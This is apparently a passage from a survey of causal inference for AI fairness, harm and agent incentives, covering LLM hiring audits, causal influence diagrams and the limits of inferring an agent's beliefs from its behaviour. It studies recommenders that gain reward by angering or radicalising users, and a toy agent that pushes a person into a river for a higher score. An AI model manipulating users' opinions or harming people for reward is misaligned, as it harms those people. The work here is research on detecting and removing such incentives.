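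For race, Rho and colleagues report a spurious effect with a 95% interval of 0.235 to 0.277, and direct and indirect effects of exactly zero. They conclude that COMPAS satisfies Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness with respect to race. But the direct and indirect effects are zero because of the causal diagram they chose. In that diagram, no chain of arrows leads from race to the score, and only hidden common causes connect the two, so both effects would be zero whatever the data.

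The diagram also determines what the interval means. Under this diagram, changing race alters nobody's score, so the spurious effect is the difference between the shares of African-American and other defendants with high scores, which is 0.254 in the data. The interval around it reflects the limited sample and the method's approximations, not uncertainty about what would have happened to anyone had their race been different. Rho and colleagues describe the spurious effect as the increase in a person's chance of a high score had that person been African-American, but that increase is zero under their diagram.

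The COMPAS diagram has no arrow from race to criminal record, which is a questionable assumption. Rho and colleagues introduce their method with an example in which race does affect a defendant's record, because a biased judge may treat the same conduct more strictly. If the COMPAS diagram included this arrow, part of the 25-point gap could be an indirect effect, and the program could fail the test. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that a different discovery program might produce a different diagram. A system that satisfies counterfactual fairness can also still discriminate if, as they argue, a spurious effect can be unfair. For example, software may work out where people live and use that against African-American defendants.

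The direct effect of age is the increase in the chance of a high score for people over 30 if COMPAS treated them as under 30 but their criminal records stayed the same. Its interval is 0.033 to 0.451, which suggests that COMPAS assigns lower risk to older defendants but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. The interval for the reverse comparison, in which COMPAS treats younger people as over 30, is −0.235 to 0.001, which includes zero. For sex, the direct effect is again zero by assumption, and the intervals for the other two effects include zero.

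Another problem is that these intervals depend on a prior, the weights the analyst gives to the possible models before seeing any data. Rho and colleagues explain their interval as covering 95% of the models that could have produced the data, but there are infinitely many such models, so the percentage has no meaning until someone decides how much weight each one gets.

More data do not remove this dependence. In a hypothetical town, a share q of the people would have had the opposite employment status in the other group, and the rest would have had the same one. Half of each kind have jobs, so every value of q from 0 to 1 produces the same records. An analyst who starts by treating all values of q as equally likely will report a 95% interval of 0.025 to 0.975, even after a billion records. An analyst whose prior favours low values, in this case the distribution of the smallest of nine random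 numbers between 0 and 1, will report 0.003 to 0.34 from the same records.

The prior matters little for the COMPAS race interval, because the assumed diagram identifies the spurious effect. It could matter for age, where the lower limit is only 0.033 and a different prior could extend the interval to zero, leaving open the possibility of no direct effect. Rho and colleagues suggest that an auditor who wants the worst case can report the lowest and highest sampled values instead of the middle 95%. This is safer, although the sampler may never reach the true extremes. An auditor can also use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much hidden confounding would overturn a verdict.

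### Whether anyone could have been of another race

All of this work assumes that it makes sense to ask what a system would have predicted for someone had their race been different. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) critically examines this assumption. One objection is that nobody can assign a race to a person the way a doctor assigns a drug. Changing a person's race might mean changing their appearance, their parents or several generations of family history. These changes would have different effects, so "had this person been white" is ambiguous, as is "had this person not been obese", which could come about through many different actions. Someone with different ancestors and a different childhood may not even be the same person.

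Kusner and colleagues reply that denying that race can be a cause is counterproductive. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They also point out that researchers can change how others perceive a person's race, for example by randomising the names on job applications. In their view, we can call unfairness real only because plausible causal chains connect race to how people fare.

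The example of names is the strongest part of the reply because it describes something an experimenter can do. It supports the swap test, but not a claim about the record a person would otherwise have had. Anyone who makes that larger claim should specify the change they mean, such as growing up in another neighbourhood or attending another school. Auditors can then examine that change, and critics can dispute whether it captures what matters about race.

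### Swapping names in language models

Language models suit swap tests because an auditor can submit the same application twice under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 24,024 pairs of fictitious applications for about 6,000 real American job postings. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, decided whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

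The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. An earlier field experiment with 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. After a correction for the number of models tested, seven favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but only one of their models dates from 2023.

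The auditors switched off random sampling, so each pair shows what the model decided about the same application under both names. They could therefore count individual reversals, whereas a trial on people could only put bounds on the number. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted the application only under the white name in 953 pairs and only under the Black name in 443. The name changed its decision in 5.8% of pairs, but reversals in opposite directions partly cancelled, leaving the 2.12-point gap. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, changed its decision in about 15% of pairs. Every later model changed its decision in at least 2.3% of pairs, including four whose average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

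An average gap of zero therefore does not show that a model ignores names. But some of these reversals may have nothing to do with race, because a model might react to any change of name. Auditors could measure this by also swapping names within the same racial group.

An audit's results can depend on whether the model rates applicants or ranks them. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), by Vohra and Ravikiran, compared the two formats in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. In a survey of earlier work, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes that the choice between rating and ranking had effects as large as those of demographics.

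The null result for hiring is the most informative. With 12,000 additional hiring tests, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places in the ranking, which is within the margin of 0.067 they had set in advance. In lending and triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively. A penalty twice as large as their margin could have gone undetected in triage.

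Auditors also have to choose how to signal a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), by Tonneau and colleagues, used first names, dialect, previous conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male". Across 14.8 million prompts, cues for the same group changed language models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped, and the choice of cue could reverse the direction of the apparent bias. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that take actions, warns that the names auditors use also suggest a person's social class. Swapping names may therefore measure a reaction to class as well as race.

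The rest of the prompt can also reverse the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements and found that models favoured non-white candidates when an advertisement used inclusive language but penalised them when it used coded language about cultural fit. The average effect over both kinds of advertisement could be near zero, like the direct effect across the two university departments. An employer would learn more from a test that used its own advertisements and a realistic mix of its applicants.

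Even that test would hold the rest of each application fixed, so it would estimate only the direct effect of the name. A model that rejected everyone without a steady job would pass it in both river towns, including the one where employers' discrimination determines who has a job.

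## Measuring an AI agent's incentives and beliefs from its behaviour

A swap test shows how a system's decision changes when an applicant's name changes. Safety researchers also want to know what an AI agent gains by influencing people and how it expects its actions to affect them. What it gains depends partly on its task, which its developers can describe in a diagram. Its expectations are part of its internal model of the world, which an outside observer has to infer from its decisions.

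### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal diagram that marks some variables as the agent's decisions and others as the utility it should maximise. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before making it. Everitt and colleagues show how to test such diagrams for the three incentives described earlier. In their example, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. A user's original opinions affect the recommender's data about the user, which it uses to choose posts. The posts and the original opinions affect the user's later opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the later opinions.

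Each incentive requires a particular chain of arrows:

- **Response incentive on V:** a chain from V to the decision.
- **Value of control over V:** a chain from V to the utility.
- **Instrumental control incentive on V:** a chain from the decision to the utility that passes through V.

Before applying the first two tests, the analyst deletes the arrow to the agent's decision from any observation the agent can ignore. The agent can ignore an observation if the diagram implies that it adds no information about the utility once the decision and the other observations are known. For example, a university might predict students' grades from their gender and their high school. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the grade, and gender affects neither. The analyst can delete the arrow from gender to the prediction, so there is no response incentive on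 gender. A chain still leads from race through the school to the prediction, and removing the school from the model's inputs would break that chain.

In the recommender's diagram there is nothing to delete, and the tests give these results:

| Variable | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
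| Recommender's data about the user | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Later opinions | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |

"Ruled out" means that no model with this diagram has the incentive, while "possible" means only that at least one does. Everitt and colleagues prove both directions, so no test that uses the diagram alone could do better. They acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives, and that the analyst must know the causal relationships. Developers often know some of these relationships because they follow from the design of the agent and its objective.

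### Estimating the size of an incentive

Suppose the recommender's diagram describes two websites. On both, inflammatory posts leave 80% of users angry and neutral posts leave 20% angry. The table gives the average number of clicks per user.

| Posts shown | Angry users | Calm users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory, first site | 6 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Inflammatory, second site | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
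| Neutral, either site | 3 | 5.5 | 5 |

The best policy on both sites is to show inflammatory posts. To find the instrumental control incentive, we keep those posts but give users the moods that neutral posts would have produced. On the first site, clicks fall to 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, so the recommender gains 1.2 clicks per user by making people angry. On the second site, clicks stay at 5.6, so the recommender has no such incentive there. A trial that compared only the average clicks and moods under each kind of post would give the same results on both sites.

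This quantity is a path-specific effect, the part of a decision's effect that travels through the user's mood. If d* is the recommender's policy, d is the alternative and V is the mood, the calculation for the first site was

E(U[V(d)]) = Σ E(U | d*, V=v) × P(V=v | d),

where the sum runs over the possible moods. An analyst can use this formula if the records break down clicks by mood and nothing hidden affects both. The second condition can easily fail. Perhaps 80% of users are politically engaged, and inflammatory posts anger exactly these people, who would click on six such posts in any mood. The records for inflammatory posts would then match those of the first site, but calming the users down would not reduce their clicks at all.

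A better experiment would separate the two routes in time. Researchers could show people neutral posts for a month, then offer them inflammatory ones and count the clicks before the new posts affect anyone's mood. The recoloured traffic footage used the same idea, with one colour influencing the driver and another the ticketing system.

Even an accurate estimate describes the task more than the trained system, because the definition refers to optimal policies and a real recommender may never have learned that anger increases its reward. The estimate also depends on the alternative d, so the analyst has to choose a default action here too.

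### Training an agent to ignore a route

Developers may prefer to remove an incentive instead of measuring it. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts could then no longer affect the reward by changing the user's opinions. To keep the predictions about the original user, they suggest training the separate model to predict clicks on posts offered individually.

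Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate influence over it could easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. If Z is the delicate part, a path-specific objective scores an action a by

E(U(a, Z(ā))),

which is the utility if the agent took action a but Z developed as it would have under a default action ā. The agent then gains nothing by changing Z.

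With neutral posts as the default, inflammatory posts on the first website score 4.4 and neutral posts score 5, so the recommender would switch to neutral posts. On the second website, inflammatory posts still score 5.6, so it would keep showing them. 80% of users there would still become angry, but their anger would now be a side effect that does not add to the recommender's score.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a system to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. An example can prove instability, but they regard proving stability as an open problem. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand influence from many directions. But the content that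 most interests a particular user might also happen to radicalise them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a small experiment in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective, which calculates its reward as though the person always stays on the path, takes the long one. When this agent was made to act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately took the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases because the agent adapts to what has happened without having caused it on purpose.

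They also simulated a recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. None of them stopped the drift, but even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because the simulated preferences were unstable by design.

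The three versions estimate Z(ā) differently. The most principled one simulates the world under a trusted default policy, another uses a rule for how Z normally develops, and the third freezes Z at its starting value. A shortcut of this kind is necessary because experiments cannot identify the effect over more than one time step. For example, a good recommendation makes a user more loyal. Loyalty leads to more clicks, which is acceptable, but also to more exposure that changes preferences, which is not. Loyalty is therefore a recanting witness, like the neighbourhood in the fraud-filter example. A poor estimate of Z(ā) still removes the incentive as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action, but it may lead the agent to make bad decisions.

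### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer who did not build an AI agent may have only a record of its decisions and their results. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much the observer can infer from such a record. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of the world and chose whatever maximises expected utility in that model. They call any probability that follows from this model a "belief", and they make no claim about what happens inside the software. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the environment where the observer watched it. In their setup, the observer sees the agent's utility and has unlimited data on each decision.

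In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original environment, 60% of patients recover with A and 40% with B. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. At that level, all patients recover if given A and half recover if given B. The hospital then considers using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The observer wants to know which treatment the system will choose for these patients.

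The second drug changes nothing for the 40% who were already at level 1. For the other 60%, the agent's model could contain any prediction, because the observer has never seen how it expects them to respond at level 1. The results that the agent expects from each treatment therefore have these limits:

- Treatment A: at least 40% recover, and at most 40% + 60% = 100%.
- Treatment B: at least 20% recover, and at most 20% + 60% = 80%.

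Bellot and colleagues call the difference between the two expected results the preference gap. Here the gap is A's expected recovery rate minus B's, which lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. These bounds are sharp, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. One model that fits the record predicts 80% recovery with A and 20% with B, while another predicts 40% with A and 80% with B.

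The interval is 1.2 wide, twice the share of patients who were not already at level 1, which makes it hard to rule out a treatment. With the same recovery rates among level-1 patients, the observer could rule out treatment B only if more than two-thirds of patients had originally been at level 1. If a treatment does not affect the variable that changes, data can rule out a decision only if the new condition already held in more than half of cases.

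The table shows how the interval changes with what the observer knows. A gap of 1 would mean that the agent expects every patient to recover with A and none with B.

| What the observer knows | Preference gap, A minus B |
|---|---|
| Everyone will be at level 1, and the agent is fully competent | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The same, but the agent's probabilities may be off by 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the agent pursues a proxy for recovery that is met in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
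| 90% of new patients are at level 1 for unknown reasons (gap for those patients) | −0.55 to 1 |
| Blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1 to 1 |

Bellot and colleagues found the second interval by random sampling, which can miss the extremes. An exact calculation that allows an error of 0.1 for each treatment gives −0.6 to 0.9. They note that their bounds for the fourth case are not sharp, so the true interval may be narrower. The last row holds for any data. An observer who knows only that something about blood pressure will change learns nothing from the agent's past behaviour about what it will do next.

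The observer can narrow the interval by watching the agent perform competently in several environments, or by knowing parts of the causal diagram, such as that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery within groups the observer has recorded. Without such help, good behaviour in testing is weak evidence about behaviour under conditions that were rare in the tests. The assumptions also make the observer's task easier, since real agents may not have accurate beliefs or a single consistent model.

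### The harm and unfairness an agent expects

Bellot and colleagues apply the same approach to an agent's beliefs about harm. They use Richens, Beard and Thompson's definition with a binary outcome, so the quantity is the fraction of people harmed according to the agent's own model. A competent agent knows how many people do well under each action, as does someone who has read a trial, so the bounds on its belief are the Fréchet bounds given earlier. If 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with a drug, a competent agent may believe that the drug harms anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. Whether its model resembles treatment 1 or treatment 2 from the opening example cannot be determined from its behaviour.

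The paper's theorem has a different formula, which bounds the share of people who would do well under both actions and gives 0.3 to 0.5 for these figures. The proof correctly reduces expected harm to P(Y0=1, Y1=0), but then applies the bounds for the wrong pair of outcomes. Anyone who used the printed formula would conclude that an agent giving treatment 1 expects to harm at least 30% of patients, when the agent could believe it harms none. The two intervals always have the same width, at most 0.5, so the paper's general conclusion that behaviour partly reveals expected harm still holds.

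Behaviour reveals much less about unfairness. Let S be a protected attribute, c a person's record and Y the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bellot and colleagues define a fairness gap as the outcome the agent believes a person would have had as a member of another group, minus the outcome it expects for them as they are, with the decision held fixed. The sharp bounds are

−E(Y | s, c) ≤ fairness gap ≤ 1 − E(Y | s, c),

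where E(Y | s, c) is the average outcome of that decision for people in group s with record c.

The interval is always 1 wide and includes zero. Suppose that 70% of the borrowers with a certain record in one group repay their loans. The lender's AI system may believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have repaid as members of the other group, so the gap is between −0.7 and 0.3. Better data on repayment would move the interval but not shorten it. An observer therefore cannot show from such data that an agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

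The two results differ because the agent has taken both actions, so the observer knows the average outcome of each, but nobody has changed a borrower's group. The bounds also allow for any amount of hidden confounding between group and outcome, which made the intervals of Wu and colleagues exactly 1 wide as well.

This fairness gap differs from the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, which is about whether the decision would change if the person's group were different. An agent could approve the same loans regardless of applicants' groups and still believe that group affects repayment. Rerunning the agent with the same random seed and a different group in the input would show whether its decision changes, but not what it expects to happen to the borrower. One could also ask the agent what it expects, but Bellot and colleagues leave this out of their analysis because an agent's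 statements may not match what it will do.

### Recovering a causal model from an adaptable agent

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well to many changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, and that an observer can reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another as the environment changes.

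Suppose an agent guesses whether a machine part is faulty, scoring 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. An observer tells it that a technician has replaced a random share q of the parts with sound ones. If the agent believes that a share p of the original parts were faulty, it now believes that (1 − q) × p are. It should guess "faulty" when this share is above 0.5 and "sound" when it is below. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then (1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5, so p = 0.8.

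The observer can then ask the same questions about machines that someone has deliberately run hot. If the agent now switches at q = 0.444, it believes that 90% of parts would be faulty at high temperatures. Repeating this for other variables shows which variables affect which others, and by how much. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's decisions are enough to recover every causal relationship among the variables that influence its utility, including variables the agent cannot observe.

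The theorem requires the observer to know the agent's utility function and to see its decisions under a very large set of changes, covering all the relevant variables and random mixtures of changes to them. The best decision must also depend on the environment. The theorem has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects only the spread of the outcomes and not their average, since changing it would not alter the best decision. If the agent performs slightly below the optimum, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links.

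Richens and Everitt's result is consistent with the wide intervals of Bellot and colleagues, because Richens and Everitt assume the observer knows the agent's response to every change, while Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can predict about changes the agent has not yet faced. A developer can come closer to knowing all of the agent's responses by testing it in many simulated environments.

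The recovered model is a causal Bayesian network, which gives the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Richens and Everitt state that it can be used to answer all questions about interventions. It is enough for interventional measures such as blameworthiness, but not for counterfactual ones such as the fraction harmed. Treatments 1 and 2 have the same network, so an agent that maximises survival would make the same decisions in both cases, however many changes the observer tried. Richens and Everitt's suggestion that such models could support methods based on causal definitions of harm, fairness and incentives therefore goes too far for counterfactual definitions. An observer could learn more from the agent's decisions if its objective penalised counterfactual harm, because its choice between the two drugs might then depend on how many people it expected each to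 harm.

The 2024 theorem also does not cover tasks in which an instrumental control incentive can arise. It assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its utility by changing the environment, but a recommender can affect its utility by changing its users' opinions. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment and gives an algorithm for recovering the causal model.

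*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals. An exception is an agent that looks only one step ahead, which can behave optimally without learning how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another. Success at short tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent has a model an observer could extract.

All of these methods need evidence that the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that observing an agent's policy is not enough to identify how the world works. If the agent does not perform well in the real environment, an observer can construct a false model in which the same behaviour looks nearly optimal. That model would explain the agent's decisions but wrongly predict their effects. The observer therefore has to check that the agent performs well in the real environment before treating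 its decisions as a source of causal knowledge.

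## Assumptions that turn an interval into a number

When 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover with a drug, the drug may harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of them. An analyst can still report a single figure by assuming something about how each patient's two outcomes are related. Three such assumptions give three different answers:

| Assumption | Always well | Helped | Harmed | Never well |
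|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug never harms anyone | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Each patient's two outcomes are independent | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone who fails to recover on the drug would have recovered without it | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

All three rows reproduce the trial's recovery rates, so the trial supports them equally and the harm figure depends only on which assumption is made. Other data can sometimes show that an assumption is false, but each assumption has a part that no data could refute.

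### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is the assumption that an action never changes anyone's outcome in one specified direction. Here it means that Y1 is at least as good as Y0 for every patient. Using this assumption to estimate harm is circular, because it is the same as assuming that the harm is 0.

Assuming that an action never prevents the event is more useful for estimating blame. Under this assumption, Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity becomes the exact answer. In the running example, without confounding, the probability that the drug caused a given recovery is then 37.5%, the bottom of the earlier range.

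For outcomes measured on a scale, monotonicity usually only narrows the range. Chaoge and colleagues study the probability that a person who reached one threshold with treatment would have fallen below a lower one without it. Suppose that 50% of patients would score at least 60 on a health scale with treatment. Without treatment, 30% would score at least 60 and another 10% would score between 50 and 60. Without assuming monotonicity, between 20% and 100% of the treated patients who reach 60 would otherwise have scored below 50. If treatment never lowers anyone's score, the range is 20% to 40%.

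Under monotonicity, the 30% of patients who would reach 60 untreated also reach it with treatment. Another 20% reach 60 only because of the treatment. Without it, all of that 20% might have scored below 50, or up to half of them might have scored between 50 and 60. So among the 50% of patients who reach 60 with treatment, the share who would have scored below 50 without it is between 10/50 and 20/50, or 20% to 40%. Chaoge and colleagues show that this share is a single number if the two thresholds are the same, since the outcome then has only two relevant values.

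A trial and records of people's own choices together provide a partial test of monotonicity. A person's natural outcome, Y, is always either Y0 or Y1. If Y0 never exceeds Y1, then Y lies between them for every person, whatever that person chooses. Averaging over the population gives

P(Y0=1) ≤ P(Y=1) ≤ P(Y1=1).

In the earlier example of a drug on sale, 50% of people would recover if nobody took the drug, but only 45% recover when people choose for themselves. This violates the first inequality, so the drug must harm someone. The first inequality fails when the drug lowers the recovery rate among people who choose it, and the second fails when the drug would lower the rate among people who decline it.

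A drug fails the test exactly when the lower bound on the fraction harmed is above zero. Because that bound is sharp, no stricter test is possible with the same figures. But passing the test does not confirm monotonicity. Suppose treatment 2 harms 10% of people, and patients toss a coin to decide whether to take it. Natural recovery is then 65%, which lies between 50% and 80%, so the drug passes.

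Under monotonicity, the drug cannot lower the recovery rate in any group of patients, so dividing patients by recorded characteristics provides further tests. The drug that lowered survival from 90% to 70% among carriers of a genetic marker fails such a test, although it raised survival overall. But a drug can pass in every recorded group and still harm some patients who have the same recorded characteristics as those it helps. Only knowledge of how the drug works can rule out such harm, unless almost everyone in a group does well on the drug or badly without it.

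### Independence given covariates

Independence means that whether a patient would recover untreated gives no information about whether the same patient would recover on the drug. The fraction harmed is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, as in the model of treatment 2.

Few analysts would assume that two outcomes of the same person are unrelated, since age alone could affect both. A more cautious version assumes independence only among people with the same recorded features X, or covariates. With μ0(X) and μ1(X) as the recovery rates without and with the drug, it gives

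P(Y0=1, Y1=0) = average of μ0(X) × (1 − μ1(X)).

For the genetic marker, the fraction harmed is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 among carriers and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 among the rest, or 0.14 overall. The earlier section on bounds also described a characteristic that splits patients in half. One half recovers 90% of the time either way, and the other half's recovery rate rises from 10% to 70%. The fractions harmed are then 0.09 and 0.03, or 0.06 overall. The same recovery rates of 50% and 80% can therefore give an estimate of 6%, 10% or 14% harmed, depending on which features were recorded.

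Recording another feature can show that the independence assumption is false. If the drug lowered carriers' recovery rate from 95% to 65% and raised everyone else's from 5% to 95%, it would harm at least 15% of patients, not the 10% calculated by assuming independence. But no trial can refute the assumption that potential outcomes are independent conditional on everything the trial recorded. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any set of outcome rates, some causal model with independent potential outcomes produces exactly those rates.

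An analyst can at least judge the likely direction of the error. Unrecorded good health usually makes people more likely to recover both with and without a drug, and assuming independence then overstates the harm. The assumption would understate the harm if the unrecorded factor were the vigorous immune system mentioned at the start, which protects people from the disease but also provokes an allergy to the drug.

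### Preserved ranks and invertible mechanisms

For continuous outcomes, a common assumption is that everyone would have the same rank under either action. A patient at the 30th percentile with treatment would also be at the 30th percentile without it. If F1 gives the percentile of each outcome with treatment and F0 gives it without treatment, a treated patient with outcome y would have had outcome F0⁻¹(F1(y)) if untreated. The assumption identifies every individual's missing outcome.

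Suppose scores on a health scale follow a bell curve under each action, and each patient keeps the same rank under both. Untreated patients average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and treated patients average 60 with a standard deviation of 20. A treated patient who scored 80 is one standard deviation above average and would have scored 60 untreated, so the treatment added 20 points. One who scored 20 is two standard deviations below average and would have scored 30 untreated, so the treatment lowered the score by 10 points. Unlike monotonicity, the assumption of preserved ranks allows for harm. Here the treatment lowers the score of everyone more than one standard deviation below average, about 16% of patients.

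Preserved ranks are a special case of an invertible mechanism. In an invertible mechanism, the outcome depends on the action and a single noise value U, and each outcome under a given action corresponds to one value of U. Researchers also call these mechanisms "bijective", as in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023). To find a patient's missing outcome, an analyst works out U from the recorded outcome, then recalculates the outcome with the same U and the other action.

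Invertibility alone does not give a single answer. The scores above fit a model with Y1 = 60 + 20U and Y0 = 50 + 10U, where U follows a standard normal distribution, and in this model the treatment lowers the scores of 16% of patients. The scores fit equally well if Y0 = 50 − 10U, which reverses the ranks, but the treatment then lowers the scores of 37% of patients. The two models of executive pay in the section on fairness differed in the same way. To get a single answer, the analyst must also assume that a higher U means a higher outcome under both actions, which is again the assumption of preserved ranks.

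Data on people's characteristics before treatment can refute the assumption that treatment preserves ranks. If older patients tend to rank near the top without treatment and near the bottom with it, some patients must have changed places. But no trial could detect patients changing places with others who have the same recorded characteristics. Kusner and colleagues' predictor of law students' grades relies on this untestable part of the assumption, because it used each student's difference from the average for their race and sex.

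### Gumbel-max mechanisms

Outcomes such as a choice among five drugs have no natural order, so ranks are undefined. Oberst and Sontag proposed using the Gumbel-max mechanism for such outcomes. If we picture it as the race described earlier for tokens, each patient keeps the same random times under every action.

With only two outcomes, the Gumbel-max model is equivalent to monotonicity. Let E₁ be the time for recovery and E₀ the time for no recovery. An untreated patient, whose two outcomes each have probability 0.5, recovers if E₁ < E₀. On the drug, the patient recovers if E₁/0.8 < E₀/0.2, or E₁ < 4 × E₀. Anyone who meets the first condition also meets the second, so the fraction harmed is 0. An analyst who fitted a Gumbel-max model to a trial of treatment 2 would conclude that it harms nobody, when it harms 10% of patients.

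With three outcomes, Gumbel-max gives a distinct answer. In an earlier example, 50% of untreated patients die, 10% survive with a disability and 40% recover fully. With treatment, the figures are 20%, 50% and 30%.

| Assumption | Share worse off with treatment |
|---|---|
| None | 10% to 50% |
| Monotonicity | Refuted, because full recoveries fall |
| Preserved ranks, from death to full recovery | 10% |
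| Gumbel-max | 14.5% |
| Independence | 30% |

The Gumbel-max answer also depends on how the analyst defines the categories. In this example, every patient the mechanism counts as worse off has a disability with treatment but would have recovered fully without it. If the hospital had recorded death and disability together as "not fully recovered", the mechanism would imply that 10% of patients, rather than 14.5%, lost a full recovery.

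A Gumbel-max model can reproduce any set of outcome probabilities, so overall results cannot refute it, though results for groups sometimes can. For example, the figures for carriers of the genetic marker imply that at least 10% of patients are harmed, which contradicts a Gumbel-max model fitted to all patients together. Nothing could refute it within the smallest groups the data describe. There is also no particular reason to think diseases behave like a Gumbel-max sampler.

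### Learned structural models

Another approach is to train a neural network to learn the mechanism from the data. The network turns an action and some random noise into an outcome, and training adjusts it until its outcomes match the recorded ones. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst infers the noise behind a recorded case and reruns the network with the same noise and a different action. Richens and colleagues cite such models in medical imaging, robot navigation and text generation as evidence that deep learning can support counterfactual reasoning in complex settings.

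A good fit is not enough, however. As Nasr-Esfahany and Kiciman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models*, warn, a learned model can match all the data and still give wrong counterfactuals. The running example shows how. Suppose that three networks draw a noise value u evenly between 0 and 1, and predict that untreated patients recover if u is below 0.5:

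- One network predicts recovery on the drug if u is below 0.8. Everyone who would recover untreated also recovers on the drug, so the fraction harmed is 0.
- Another predicts recovery on the drug if u is above 0.2. Patients with u below 0.2 recover only without the drug, so the fraction harmed is 0.2.
- Another draws a separate noise value for the treated outcome, so the fraction harmed is 0.1.

All three predict recovery rates of 50% and 80%, so they would score equally well on any test against data from real patients. The network's design and training details determine which one is chosen, and this may amount to an unstated assumption.

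Testing a network on simulated patients, whose counterfactual outcomes are known, shows that it works on real patients only if they resemble the simulated ones. Agreement among several networks is also weak evidence if they share a design. A more informative test is to train a second network to match the data while disagreeing with the first as much as possible. If this succeeds, the data do not support the first network's answer over the second's.

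### Shortlists that help people classify images

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) compares a strong form of monotonicity with a weaker one that experiments can check. The paper studies software that gives a person a shortlist of possible labels for an image, called a prediction set, and requires them to choose from it. The shortlist removes tempting wrong answers, but sometimes it also removes the right one. The software harms a user when they mislabel an image that they would have labelled correctly without the shortlist.

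Their stronger assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, concerns a single person looking at a single image. If that person would pick the correct label from a long list, they would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. The shortlist can then do harm only by omitting the correct label, so

harm = P(user is right alone, and the shortlist omits the correct label).

Before anyone uses the software, a developer can calculate this from the choices people make without help. But no experiment can check the assumption, because it compares two choices by the same person in the same situation. Straitouri and colleagues advise caution about relying on it when the stakes are high.

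The weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, concerns success rates. It states that, for any given image, people choosing from a shorter list that contains the correct label succeed at least as often as people choosing from a longer one. This gives only bounds. The lower bound is the formula above, and the upper bound adds

P(user is wrong alone, and the shortlist includes the correct label).

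The extra term covers the worst case, in which users make as many mistakes with these shortlists as they would alone, but on images they would otherwise have got right.

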